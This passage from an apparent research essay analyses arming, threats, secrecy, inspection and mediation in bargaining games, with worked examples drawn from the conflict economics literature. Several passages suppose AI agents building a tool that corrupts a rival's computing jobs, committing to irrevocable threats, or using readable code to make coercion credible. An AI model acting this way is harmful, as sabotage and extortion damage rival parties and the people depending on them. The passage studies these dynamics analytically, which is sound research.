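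In the last section, hidden strength led to war because chance had already made some countries strong. Here each side chooses its capacity, and secrecy removes the reason to acquire any. Neither side then has hidden capacity, so they reach a deal.

When capacity is only partly visible, each side still builds some. If an inspector discovers each side's capacity with probability one-half, each unit of capacity earns a quarter of a unit on average. Each side then builds 5 units and ends up with about 49.4.

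Inspection can have this effect even when it is voluntary. If each side can choose whether to prove its capacity, Side 1 can build 10, demonstrate it and collect 55, for a net payoff of 52.5. Side 2 can do the same, so both arm, both offer proof and both end up with a net 47.5. Each side would take the other's silence as a sign that it is harmless, much as used-car buyers took a seller's silence as a sign of a bad car, so a side with real capacity has every reason to prove it. The conditional devices that DiGiovanni and Clifton designed to make disclosure safe would help it do so.

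Both sides would gain if neither could prove anything. But neither would give up that ability unilaterally, because if only side 1 could offer proof, side 1 would get 52.5 and side 2 would get 45. So choosing whether to become verifiable is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same four pairs of payoffs.

### Capacity that also wins fights

Secrecy removes the incentive only when the capacity is purely destructive, meaning its use hurts the other side without benefiting the owner. If the corrupting tool also let the first company take over the processor time that the crashed jobs had been using, the company would gain from running the tool even if its rival had never heard of it.

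Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, models arms of this kind. Sides A and B compete for a prize $T$. They spend $e_A$ and $e_B$ on arms, and side A wins a war with probability

$$\frac{e_A}{e_A + e_B}.$$

War destroys part of the prize $T$ and leaves the winner with a fraction $\varphi$ of it. The sides can instead settle and share equally what they save by not fighting. In equilibrium, each side spends $\varphi T/4$ on arms. If the prize is 100 and war would destroy a fifth of it, each side spends 20. If they settle, each gets half the prize and has 30 left after its spending on arms.

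They would also spend 20 each if they knew they were going to fight, although each would then be left with only 20 on average. Purely destructive capacity would be a waste of money in that case, because there would be no deal for it to improve. Spending on fight-winning arms also rises with the stakes. In Skaperdas's model, each side would spend 200 if the prize were 1,000, though he finds that spending falls if the sides adopt a division rule that gives less weight to the disagreement point.

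The sides would still buy these arms if they could hide them. Suppose both sides are unarmed and expect to divide the prize equally. In this model, a side that spends anything defeats one that spends nothing, so side A could secretly spend 1, reject the deal and win a war for a prize still worth 80. That leaves it with 79 instead of 50. The formula for winning makes this result extreme, but the incentive is more general. The capacity to win a fight raises its owner's disagreement payoff even when it is secret, and the owner can collect that payoff by rejecting the deal. Secrecy would then bring back the danger of war that Fearon described.

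The effect of transparency depends partly on what an agent could build. Capacity that can only destroy is valuable only if the agent can prove it exists, whereas capacity that wins fights has some value even without proof. Many real tools would fall in between. For instance, an agent that can shut down a competitor's servers might take some of the competitor's customers, but not all of them.

### A general measure of threat power

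The half-unit rule in the simple example follows from a more general theory. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that when two players can make binding agreements and pay each other, the solutions that Nash, Raiffa and Selten proposed all give the same answer. Kalai and Kalai calculate it by splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The solution, which they call the cooperative-competitive or "coco" value, is the highest payoff in the cooperative part plus the minimax value of the competitive part.

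They illustrate it with two hot-dog vendors in a town with 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If both vendors go to the same place, they split the customers there equally.

| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and make $400 between them. If vendor 2 went to the airport instead, they could make $680, which is $340 each when split equally. In the competitive part, both threaten to go to the beach, where vendor 1 makes $200 more than vendor 2. Adding half of that difference, $100, to vendor 1's $340 and subtracting it from vendor 2's gives values of $440 and $240. They can reach these values if vendor 1 has the beach to itself and pays vendor 2 $160.

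Suppose vendor 2 could also spread a rumour about food poisoning that would halve the number of customers everywhere. If both vendors were at the beach, the rumour would cost vendor 1 $150 and vendor 2 $50, cutting vendor 1's lead from $200 to $100. Vendor 1's value would then drop to $390 and vendor 2's would rise to $290. A threat that damages everyone favours the party with less to lose, so the same rumour would be useless as a threat for vendor 1, which would lose three times as much as vendor 2.

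Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies five conditions. One of them is that giving a player an extra option never lowers that player's value. In ordinary play, an extra option can hurt its owner because it changes what the other player expects and does. They defend the condition by imagining an arbiter, who would naturally reward players "for exposing more options". Exposing an option can help the arbiter find a better outcome for both players. But the condition applies equally to new ways of doing damage and new ways of creating value, and the competitive part of the coco value rewards both.

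With more than two parties, the value also depends on which groups can threaten which others. Kohlberg and Neyman define a group's threat power as the largest lead in total payoff that it can guarantee over everyone outside it. If the group has power $\delta$, everyone else together has $-\delta$. *Games of threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2018) studies the mathematics of assigning power to groups in this way. A party's value is the threat power of the groups it belongs to, averaged first over all groups of each size and then over the sizes. With two parties, this reduces to Nash's formula. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the measure to games that unfold over time.

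One of Kohlberg and Neyman's applications is bribery. Many developers each want approval for a project worth 1, and an official with no stake in the projects must approve all of them or none. Take a group made up of the official and a fraction $x$ of the developers. If $x$ is more than half, the group does best to approve the projects, which gives it a lead over the remaining developers of $2x - 1$ as a share of the total. Otherwise it does best to reject them all, which leaves the lead at zero. The average lead over all values of $x$ is a quarter, so the official can expect a quarter of the projects' total value. If two officials must both approve, they get about 42% between them, and the share approaches 100% as the number of officials with a veto grows. If either of two officials can approve the projects alone, they get only about 8% between them. By this measure, when many parties can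 each ruin a joint project, the people who carry it out get little of its value.

Other theories give threats from groups less weight. In Ray and Vohra's (2024) solution, these threats limit the possible deals but are not part of the disagreement point. A group's threat therefore matters only if the deal would otherwise break that limit, whereas Kohlberg and Neyman's formula averages the threat power of every group.

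### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The most common objection is that carrying out a threat also hurts the side that makes it. The theory partly accounts for this. If inflicting a harm of $h$ lowers side 1's own payoff by $c$, the threat is worth $(h - c)/2$ to side 1 instead of $h/2$. An older value due to Shapley ignores this loss. Kohlberg and Neyman calculate that Shapley's value gives 3.5 and 2.5 in their example, and that it does not change when Down lowers party 1's payoff further.

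But the formula still assumes that party 1 would carry out the threat. Lecture notes entitled *Credible Commitments* point out that threats, unlike promises, are a burden to whoever makes them when they fail rather than when they succeed. An agent that binds itself to a threat therefore loses nothing as long as the other side understands it and gives in. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, recalls British and American diplomats trying to warn Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, about the damage he risked doing to his country in the oil dispute of the early 1950s. They were apparently unsure whether he understood the warning, and a threat cannot work on someone who doesn't hear or understand it. Similarly, an agent might fail to parse another's code, and the other agent would then carry out an irrevocable threat even though both sides wanted a deal.

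Game theorists have also shown that threats can work without perfect commitment. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) studies two players who can hurt each other while they negotiate. Each has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that it will follow a fixed strategy no matter how much it loses by doing so. A rational player can pretend to be stubborn, so the talks become a contest over who gives in first.

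Suppose agreement would produce 100 a year, and each player demands 60 and offers the other 40. Without a deal both get nothing, but player 1 can also inflict a loss of 10 a year on player 2 without losing anything itself. Player 2 therefore loses more by waiting than player 1 does. In equilibrium, player 2 will wait only if player 1 is more likely to give in at any given moment, so player 1 must give in at a rate 25% higher than player 2's. This makes player 1's reputation for stubbornness grow faster, because the more likely a player was to give in, the more stubborn it looks when it hasn't. To make up the difference, player 2 often has to give in at the very start. By Abreu and Pearce's formula, it does so with probability 0.75 if each player has one chance in a thousand of really being stubborn, and 0.94 if each has one chance in a million.

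Player 2 would do better to ask for less. As the chance of stubbornness shrinks towards zero, the players' payoffs approach 55 and 45, which the half-unit rule predicts for a harm of 10. Abreu and Pearce (2015) apply related reasoning to both Nash's original game and repeated games with contracts in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, and conclude that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in the repeated setting.

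These results weaken the objection about cost, but transparency can still matter. The 2007 paper notes that reputation can fail when a player suffers from a "lack of transparency", because an opponent who cannot tell which strategy it faces may be afraid to respond as that player wants. Abreu and Pearce avoid this problem by assuming that stubborn players truthfully announce their strategies, and agents with readable code could reveal theirs by showing the code.

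A second objection is that the parties have to deal with others later. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how extortion differs from ordinary bargaining, argues that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000, because it encourages others to make demands. In the arming example, suppose that side 2 would lose a further $k$ in this way from any deal made under threat. Agreement is then worth only $100 - k$, and side 1's share falls by half of $k$. With a capacity of 10, side 1 ends up with $52.5 - k/2$, so arming leaves it worse off once $k$ is more than 5. In this case, a modest concern for reputation removes the incentive to arm, even if side 2 does not refuse to pay outright.

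The threatening side may also have a reputation to build, since an agent that expects to deal with many others could benefit from carrying out one threat at a loss while they watch. Side 2's reputational loss from giving in, $k$, depends on outsiders finding out. If the two agents can inspect each other but keep their settlement confidential, $k$ may be close to zero. Transparency between the two agents therefore favours the threatener, but either side could benefit if outsiders can observe them too.

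Nash argued that the equal split was the only stable outcome of the second stage, using a test in which the players are slightly unsure which pairs of demands are compatible. Duman and Trockel prove that every unequal split passes a corresponding test that describes the uncertainty differently. They conclude that the equal split is no more stable than the others.

Both sides still have an incentive to arm when the split is unequal, but the stronger bargainer may no longer want to stop. If side 1 gets 70% of whatever agreement adds, each unit of its capacity is worth 0.7 and each unit of side 2's is worth 0.3. With the same costs as before, side 1 builds 14 and side 2 builds 6. Side 1 ends up with 73.1, compared with 70 if neither had armed, while side 2 drops from 30 to 21.1. This is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the stronger bargainer is better off when both arm. With these costs,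 this holds when its share of the surplus is above about 59%. It would then have no reason to accept an agreement not to arm, or to give up the ability to prove what it can do, unless the other side paid it to.

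## The view that reliable settlement encourages arming

In the last section a deal was certain, and arms changed only its terms. If a deal is not certain, arming is also risky. When both agents in the cluster have the corrupting tool and the talks fail, each company's hours drop from 30 to 10. An agent that fears this may decide not to build the tool. Inspection that makes agreement reliable removes that danger, and with it this reason not to build the tool.

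Economists call this sort of effect moral hazard, meaning people take more risks when something protects them from the consequences. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, apply the idea to peace talks. They treat war as the "punishment" for arming and entering a dispute, so settling disputes more reliably makes the punishment milder. They cite evidence from the political scientist Alan Kuperman that the prospect of humanitarian intervention emboldened weaker groups to provoke stronger ones.

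### Why matched arms rarely keep the peace

Fearon's models take each side's strength as given, but *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) lets two countries choose theirs. In each period, both countries simultaneously decide how much of their income to spend on arms, which improve their chance of winning a war. Each then sees what the other has bought and decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, the arms expire and the countries start again in the next period. If one attacks, the winner takes some of the loser's future income and the game ends. The countries therefore have full capability transparency from the start, but they cannot bind themselves not to attack.

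An example in the working paper version, Jackson and Morelli (2007), shows that the outcome depends on how much war costs. Suppose each country has an income of 100 a period and values each period half as much as the one before, so all its future income is worth 100 today. The winner of a war takes half of the loser's future income, and the other half goes to waste. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total arms. If war costs each side more than 50, a country would lose more than it gained by attacking even an unarmed neighbor, so the two can live in peace without arms. If war costs less than 12.5, both can end up spending 37.5 on arms and fighting immediately, because war ends the spending on arms. Between these two costs, every equilibrium has some chance of war in every period.

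Equal forces alone do not keep countries in this middle range at peace. If both clearly prefer peace at their current level of arms, either one can save money by buying slightly less, and the other still won't attack. But once both have cut their arms far enough, one of them can gain by arming heavily and attacking. Peace between armed countries lasts only if they are exactly indifferent between peace and war, and a slight change in the cost of war would end that indifference.

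In equilibrium, then, each country picks its arms at random from several levels. Jackson and Morelli also suggest a more natural reading, in which many countries each choose a level without knowing which opponent they will face. The probabilities then describe how common each level is. Jackson and Morelli prove that three kinds of country must be present. Doves have few arms and never attack, but others sometimes attack them. Hawks attack some weaker countries, and nobody attacks them. Deterrents have enough arms to keep at least some hawks from attacking them, though they would do better with a different level of arms if they faced only weaker opponents.

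It is less obvious why there must be deterrents than why there would be hawks and doves. Suppose there were no deterrents. Hawks would attack doves but not each other. A dove that became a hawk would pay the same extra amount for arms whichever opponent it met, but the change would start a war with a dove and prevent one with a hawk. Because war destroys value, the change is worth more against a hawk. So if becoming a hawk is worthwhile against doves, it is even more so against hawks, and every country would become a hawk. If it isn't worthwhile against doves, countries choose the high level of arms only for protection, which makes them deterrents.

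Consider an example with the same income and discounting, but in which the winner takes all of the loser's future income and war costs each side 52. Doves spend nothing on arms, deterrents spend 12 and hawks spend 20. A hawk beats a dove with probability 0.9, while a hawk beats a deterrent, and a deterrent beats a dove, with probability 0.65. A peaceful future is worth 88 to a hawk in equilibrium. A hawk attacks a dove because it expects to gain 0.9 × 200 − 52 = 128, but it doesn't attack a deterrent because it would expect only 0.65 × 200 − 52 = 78.

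Jackson and Morelli's formulas then give 20% doves, 70% deterrents and 10% hawks. War breaks out when a hawk meets a dove, which happens in 4% of periods. Each country's expected total is 176, compared with 200 if neither ever armed. More decisive weapons make war rarer in this model. If a hawk's chance against a dove rises to 0.95, more countries choose the deterrent level and the chance of war falls to about 3%.

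This kind of deterrence requires each side to predict correctly what the other will do. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) finds that weapons clearly deter when both sides have complete information. When each is unsure how the other will act, larger stocks of weapons can make peace easier or harder to sustain. Verifying an opponent's arsenal may therefore not be enough to make deterrence work.

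### More settlements and more hawks

Jackson and Morelli next suppose that, with some probability, a hawk and a dove can make a binding settlement. The dove pays the hawk just enough to call off the attack, and the agreement lasts for one period. The countries find out whether a settlement is possible only after they have armed. Between AI agents, decision transparency might make such a settlement binding, since the dove could check that the hawk's program would not attack after taking the money.

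In the example, the hawk needs a payment of 40, the difference between 128 and 88. The dove would rather pay than fight, because paying leaves it with 48 and war leaves it with −32. As settlement becomes more likely, the numbers change as follows:

| Chance that a settlement is possible | Doves | Deterrents | Hawks | Hawk meets dove | War | Average spending on arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
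| **0%** | 20% | 70% | 10% | 4% | 4% | 10.4 |
| **50%** | 20% | 65% | 15% | 6% | 3% | 10.8 |
| **90%** | 20% | 55% | 25% | 10% | 1% | 11.6 |

War becomes rarer, but disputes become more common and the countries' arms more unequal. When settlement is impossible, war is also more likely than before. Hawks gain nothing from settlement, because the payment only makes up for the war they didn't fight, but doves gain because they can now pay to avoid war. If nothing else changed, every country would want to be a dove instead of a deterrent. The share of hawks has to rise until the added risk of being a dove cancels out this advantage.

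Each country can still expect exactly 176 in every row, so everything the countries save by fighting less goes into arms. In the introduction to their working paper, Jackson and Morelli say that more settlement can even reduce welfare, because countries arm to improve their bargaining positions. Their formal result for three arms levels shows only that welfare stays the same. They expect welfare to rise once settlement is so likely that no country needs the deterrent level, but with these numbers that never happens.

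The prediction about disputes is less robust than the one about arms, although Jackson and Morelli say that larger payments give similar results. If hawks and doves use the split-the-surplus rule, the hawk gets its 128 plus half of what a settlement saves. When a settlement is possible half the time, the formulas under this rule give 13% doves and 12% hawks. Average spending on arms rises further, to about 11.4, but hawks meet doves in only 3.2% of periods, less often than with no settlement.

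The working paper compares the model's predictions with data from the Correlates of War project, which records wars and lesser military disputes between states. From 1816 to 2000, the number of disputes per country rose (p = 0.00005), and so did the variation between countries in the share of the population serving in the military (p = 0.04). The number of wars per country fell, although the evidence for that decline is weaker (p = 0.09). All three changes are in the direction the model predicts if settlement became more likely.

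Jackson and Morelli offer this only as a suggestion for further work. The number of countries, their resources and the technology of war all changed greatly over the period, and time explains only 7% of the variation in wars and 9% of the variation in military personnel. Nobody measured how likely settlement was. In the same data, negotiated settlements became less common and more disputes ended without an agreement. Jackson and Morelli reply that countries might have reached a credible understanding without signing anything, but this is hard to check. The evidence fits the model but gives little reason to prefer it to other explanations.

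More recent estimates by the economists Benmelech and Monteiro also suggest caution about how much the deterrent level matters in practice. They find that higher military spending reduces conflict, but that even sharp increases reduce it only modestly.

### Talks that raise the risk of war

Meirowitz and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion in a model where arming is secret. Two players dispute a prize worth 1. Each can remain weak or pay a cost $k$ to become strong, and neither sees the other's choice. Each then demands a share of the prize. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each player gets what it demanded plus half of anything left over. Otherwise, they fight. War shrinks the prize to $v$, and a strong player beats a weak one with probability $p$. Players of equal strength have equal chances of winning.

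How much peace is possible depends on the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{pv - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{v}{2}}.$$

The numerator of γ is what a strong player gains by fighting a weak one instead of taking half the prize, and the denominator is what it loses by fighting another strong one instead of taking half. Suppose war leaves 0.8 of the prize and a strong player beats a weak one with probability 0.9. A strong player then expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting a weak one and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting a strong one, so γ = (0.72 − 0.5)/(0.5 − 0.4) = 2.2.

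Let $q$ be the probability that each player has armed. If $q$ is at least γ/(γ + 1), or about 0.69, even a strong player would rather take half than risk meeting another strong one, so the players can always keep the peace with an equal split. If $q$ is between γ/(γ + 2), or about 0.52, and 0.69, strong players demand 0.72, weak players accept 0.28 when they meet a strong one, and war breaks out only between two strong players. If $q$ is below 0.52, weak players are no longer willing to ask for so little, and war breaks out unless both players are weak. Fewer kinds of pairs fight when $q$ is in a higher range, but within each of the two lower ranges, war becomes more likely as $q$ rises because more players are strong.

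The value of $q$ depends on the cost of arming, since the players choose whether to arm. If arming costs 0.16, each player arms with probability 0.6 in the best equilibrium, and they fight 36% of the time. Arming gains a player 0.22 against a weak opponent (0.72 instead of 0.5) and 0.12 against a strong one (0.4 from a war instead of 0.28 from giving way). Since the opponent is strong with probability 0.6, the average gain is 0.16, which equals the cost of arming.

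Now suppose the players can talk before making their demands. Each says whether it is strong, and neither can check the other's claim. When both say they are strong, they might agree on an equal split, say, one time in ten. If the players still armed 60% of the time, the chance of war would drop from 36% to 32.4%. But arming is now safer, so more players do it. The gain from arming falls back to 0.16 only when a strong player again faces a 60% chance of war. Two strong players fight in nine out of ten meetings, so this happens when two-thirds of players arm. The overall chance of war is now 40%, which is the chance that a player arms (two-thirds) times the chance that a strong player fights (60%).

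| | Chance that each player arms | Chance of war | Each player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No talks** | 60% | 36% | 0.368 |
| **Direct talks** | 67% | 40% | 0.353 |
| **Mediator** | 55% | 27% | 0.385 |

Meirowitz and colleagues prove that this happens whenever talks make peace more likely at each level of arming, provided the cost of arming is neither too low nor too high. With the numbers above, the proof applies only to a narrow range of costs, from about 0.151 to 0.168.

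The working paper version, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013), made a more extreme prediction. It assumed that talks always achieve as much peace as possible. In the example, arming would then gain a player about 0.168 at any level of arming between 52% and 69%. That is more than the cost of arming, so both players would certainly arm and then fight. The published version claims only that arming and war both increase.

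### What a mediator hides

A mediator can avoid the problem with no money, troops or information of its own. Each player privately tells the mediator whether it is strong, and the mediator then proposes a split or gives up. The mediator in this model tries only to settle the current dispute and takes the players' arms as given. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that it still reduces arming as much as any institution could without inspecting or paying the players.

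The mediator manages this by withholding some of what it learns. When a strong player meets a weak one, it usually proposes 0.72 and 0.28, but about 5% of the time it proposes an equal split. It also proposes an equal split to about 8% of pairs in which both players say they are strong, and lets the rest fight. A strong player that is offered half therefore doesn't know whether its opponent is strong. In the example, it puts the chance of a strong opponent at 69%, which makes half just acceptable.

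Strong players get no more than they could by fighting, while weak players sometimes get half instead of 0.28. Both effects make arming less attractive. In direct talks, a weak player that admits its weakness to a strong one cannot get more than 0.28, because the strong player then knows it would probably win.

The mediator still has to let some disputes end in war, or weak players would claim to be strong. Meirowitz and colleagues argue that real mediators understand the value of being able to walk away, and one mediator they interviewed confirmed this. But a mediator that keeps trying for a deal when it should walk away would weaken the players' incentive to tell the truth.

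There is little evidence for these effects outside the model. In the working paper's comparison of civil conflicts from 1989 to 2003, government armies averaged about 274,000 troops where the parties only negotiated directly and 124,000 where they used a mediator. The published article does not include this comparison, and the difference may instead arise because governments with large armies are better able to refuse mediation.

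### If the players can verify each other's strength

Unlike the players in these talks, who can lie, AI agents might be able to prove what they can do. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspection would lead to more or less arming, but their example can be extended to find out.

Suppose each player can see whether the other is strong before they bargain, and they always reach a deal, since war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Two equally strong players split the prize equally. A strong player won't accept less than 0.72 from a weak one, so suppose it gets exactly that. Arming then gains a player 0.22 whether the opponent is weak (0.72 instead of 0.5) or strong (0.5 instead of 0.28). This exceeds the 0.16 cost of arming, so both players arm for certain. They never fight, but each is left with only 0.34, less than in any row of the table.

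So the effect on arming carries over to verified inspection, while the effect on war disappears. The effect on arming also becomes stronger because the players no longer go to war. If two strong players still fought each other, arming would gain only 0.12 against a strong opponent, and each player would again arm 60% of the time.

This effect is separate from the half-unit return on verified harm, which comes from better terms. The two effects add together under the split-the-surplus rule, which gives a strong player 0.82 against a weak one, so arming gains 0.32 whether the opponent is strong or weak. If a player must give up 0.25 to arm, two players who can't see each other's strength stay unarmed and get 0.5 each, because a player that armed in secret could gain at most 0.22 by fighting. With inspection, both arm and get 0.25 each.

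In this model, inspection prevents the wars that hidden arming causes. When arming costs 0.16, inspection removes a 36% chance that war destroys a fifth of the prize, which is worth 0.036 to each player on average. But it also leads each player to spend 0.064 more on arms. Inspection would be better for both players if war were much more destructive or if they would have armed anyway.

Who sees the results also matters. Suppose a mediator could verify each player's strength but kept the results to itself. Weak players could no longer pretend to be strong, so the mediator would not need to let anyone fight. It could propose an equal split to every pair of strong players and to about 27% of the pairs in which only one is strong. Strong players would still accept half, because they wouldn't know which kind of pair they were in. Each player would then arm only 37.5% of the time, they would never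 fight, and each would get 0.44.

This arrangement depends on the mediator using equal splits as often as it can, even though it could keep the peace without them. The arrangement also fails if the players can inspect each other directly, because a strong player that knew its opponent was weak would refuse an equal split. Agents that can read each other's files may find it hard to preserve the confidentiality that restrains arming.

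### When the stronger side would rather fight

In these models, both sides prefer a deal once they have armed. But *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) finds that before either side starts to prepare, a much stronger side may prefer to commit to a fight, because both sides prepare differently when they expect to bargain.

Each side first makes an up-front investment $K$, such as buying equipment or hiring lawyers, and both sides see it. If they fight, each also spends $L$ on the fight itself. If they bargain, they avoid that cost and use the split-the-surplus rule, with the expected result of a fight as the disagreement point. Suppose the prize is 100, a side's fighting effort is $\sqrt{K} \times L$, and the stronger side's effort counts three times as much as the weaker side's. A side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, weighted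 in this way. Schaller and Skaperdas's formulas give these results:

| | They expect to bargain | They expect to fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side's up-front investment** | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| **Weaker side's up-front investment** | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| **Each side's spending on the fight** | 0 | 9 |
| **Stronger side's share or chance of winning** | 75% | 90% |
| **Stronger side's payoff** | 65.6 | 72.9 |
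| **Weaker side's payoff** | 15.6 | 0.1 |

When the weaker side expects to bargain, it invests as much as the stronger side, because its investment improves the terms and it will spend nothing on a fight. When it expects to fight, it invests almost nothing, because investing more would commit it to an expensive contest that it will probably lose. The stronger side can then invest slightly less and still win more often. It gains 7.3 by fighting, even after spending 9 to do so.

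Fighting is still wasteful here, since the two sides get a total of 73 instead of 81. The weaker side would pay the stronger one to bargain if they could also agree to limit their investments, but in the model they can't make a contract about investments. When the sides are closer in strength, both prefer to bargain. In this example, the stronger side prefers to fight only if its effort counts at least 2.3 times as much as its opponent's.

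How the two sides bargain also matters. Schaller and Skaperdas consider the case where one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the weaker side makes the offer, the stronger side almost always prefers to fight, because it would have to invest heavily to get good terms. If the stronger side makes the offer, it rarely wants to fight. Schaller and Skaperdas conclude that more equal power makes settlement easier. That conclusion may not hold where agents can't predict each other, because Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that inequality can help keep the peace when each side is unsure what the other will do.

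The stronger side also needs to commit to not bargaining. Once both sides have invested, they would both gain by settling, and a weaker side that expected this would invest 9.4 after all. Decision transparency could help the stronger side, because the weaker side has little reason to prepare if it can read a rule in the stronger side's code that rejects every offer. But a visible rule to settle whenever both sides would gain will lead both sides to invest in their bargaining positions.

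## The view that uncertainty holds arming down

States spend heavily on military secrecy and often disagree about which of them is stronger. In Fearon's account, they enter a dispute with secrets already in place. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, argue that states create the secrets themselves. Their models begin with two states that have no secrets. Both invest in military capacity, then bargain, and go to war if bargaining fails. In a large class of such models, the states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and colleagues point out that the 2008 paper shows only that conflict is unavoidable and does not compare ways of settling disputes, so it leaves open whether inspection would help.

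The one-offer example can show what changes if side 2 chooses its strength. The prize is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 if they go to war. Side 2 accepts 0.2 if it is weak but needs at least 0.6 if it is strong. In the earlier version, side 2 was strong with probability one quarter. Suppose instead that it starts weak and can become strong by giving up 0.1, and that side 1 can't see whether it has done so.

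Side 2 cannot afford to be predictable. If it always armed, side 1 would always offer 0.6, and side 2 could collect the same offer without paying for the arms. If it never armed, side 1 would always offer 0.2, and side 2 would do better to arm in secret and fight. So side 2 arms with some probability $q$, and side 1 makes the high offer with some probability $r$. Each is willing to leave its choice to chance only if both of its options are worth the same:

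$$0.4 = 0.8(1-q) + 0.2q, \qquad 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.2 + 0.4r.$$

The first equation compares side 1's payoffs from the high and low offers, and gives $q = 2/3$. The second compares side 2's payoffs from arming and staying weak, and gives $r = 3/4$. War breaks out when side 2 has armed and side 1 makes the low offer, which happens one time in six.

When side 1 can inspect side 2, it matches its offer to side 2's strength. Arming then raises the offer by 0.4 and costs side 2 0.1, so side 2 always arms, and there is never a war.

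| | Hidden arming | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that side 2 arms** | 67% | 100% |
| **Chance of war** | 17% | 0% |
| **Average spending on arms** | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| **Average loss from war** | 0.033 | 0 |
| **Side 1's payoff** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Side 2's payoff** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total is 0.9 in both cases, so everything the two sides save by not fighting goes into arms.

The match is exact because only side 1 makes an offer. An armed side 2 gets 0.6 whether it takes a deal or fights, or 0.5 after subtracting the arming cost. Side 1 can always secure 0.4 by offering 0.6. When arming is hidden, the low offer is worth no more than 0.4 to side 1, and under inspection side 1 has to offer 0.6 anyway. The match holds for any arming cost below 0.4, but not for other ways of bargaining. Suppose side 1 must offer either 0.3 or 0.7, the shares that the split-the-surplus rule gives a weak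 and a strong opponent. With hidden arming, side 2 arms 80% of the time, war breaks out 27% of the time and the total falls to 0.87, so inspection is better. Inspection was worse in the last section's example, where both sides could arm.

Secrecy reduces arming less here than it did for purely destructive capacity, which nobody would build in secret. These arms win fights, so hiding them reduces arming only from 100% to 67%. A higher cost of arming doesn't reduce that rate further. If arming cost 0.2, side 2 would still arm two-thirds of the time, because side 1 is willing to risk a low offer when side 2 arms at that rate. But side 1 would make the high offer only half the time, and war would break out a third of the time.

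Unreliable inspection can do better than either extreme. Suppose side 1 discovers side 2's strength one time in five. Side 2 still arms two-thirds of the time, but side 1 makes the high offer more often when it learns nothing, and the chance of war drops to one in thirty. The total rises to about 0.93. But if inspection succeeds more than a quarter of the time, side 2 no longer gains by staying weak, so it always arms.

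### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

In these examples, arms improve a side's terms. But if a weak state wants arms only to avoid being attacked, doubt about whether it has them could serve the same purpose. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small power that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction. In an earlier model by Joel Sobel, a country's strength was fixed, so ambiguity protected the weak at the expense of the strong. Baliga and Sjöström let the small power choose whether to arm, and find that ambiguity can benefit the strong too.

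The small power starts unarmed and can pay to develop weapons, though the attempt may fail. The big power sees neither the attempt nor the result. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost it very little. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

Inspectors can find weapons but cannot learn what the small power intends to do with them. There is a small chance that it is "crazy", Baliga and Sjöström's term for a power that values the weapons for their own sake and might, for example, share them with terrorists. A "normal" small power wants them only for defence.

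The following numbers satisfy the paper's conditions. The big power gains $a$ by attacking. Only the big power knows $a$, which is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. In each cell of the table, the big power's payoff comes first and a normal small power's second.

| | Small power armed | Small power unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Big power attacks** | *a* − 10, −5 | *a*, −15 |
| **Big power holds back** | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |

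One small power in ten is crazy. If the big power holds back while the small power is armed, it loses 12 if the small power is crazy and 2 if it isn't. The small power loses 3.2 by trying to develop weapons, and the attempt works 80% of the time.

Half of big powers are doves, with $a$ below 0, and would not attack an unarmed opponent. Another 15% are hawks, with $a$ above 7, and would attack an armed opponent even if they had no special reason to think it was crazy. The remaining 35% are opportunists, who would attack an unarmed opponent but would attack an armed one only if they had special reason to think it was crazy.

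Suppose inspections always reveal whether the small power is armed. If it is unarmed, hawks and opportunists attack, and it loses 7.5 on average. If it is armed, only hawks attack, and it loses 0.75. A normal small power therefore always tries to arm, because it averages −5.3 if it tries, including what it gives up to make the attempt, and −7.5 if it doesn't.

Now suppose there are never any inspections. Let $k$ be the cost of the attempt, $\sigma$ its chance of success and $\gamma$ the amount that weapons save their owner in a war. A normal small power is indifferent about arming when

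$$\Pr(\text{attack}) = \frac{k}{\sigma\gamma} = \frac{3.2}{0.8 \times 10} = 0.4.$$

If the big power attacks whenever $a$ is above 2, it attacks 40% of the time. This would be its best policy only if its opponent had a 35% chance of being armed, which happens if crazy small powers always try to arm and normal ones try 37.5% of the time.

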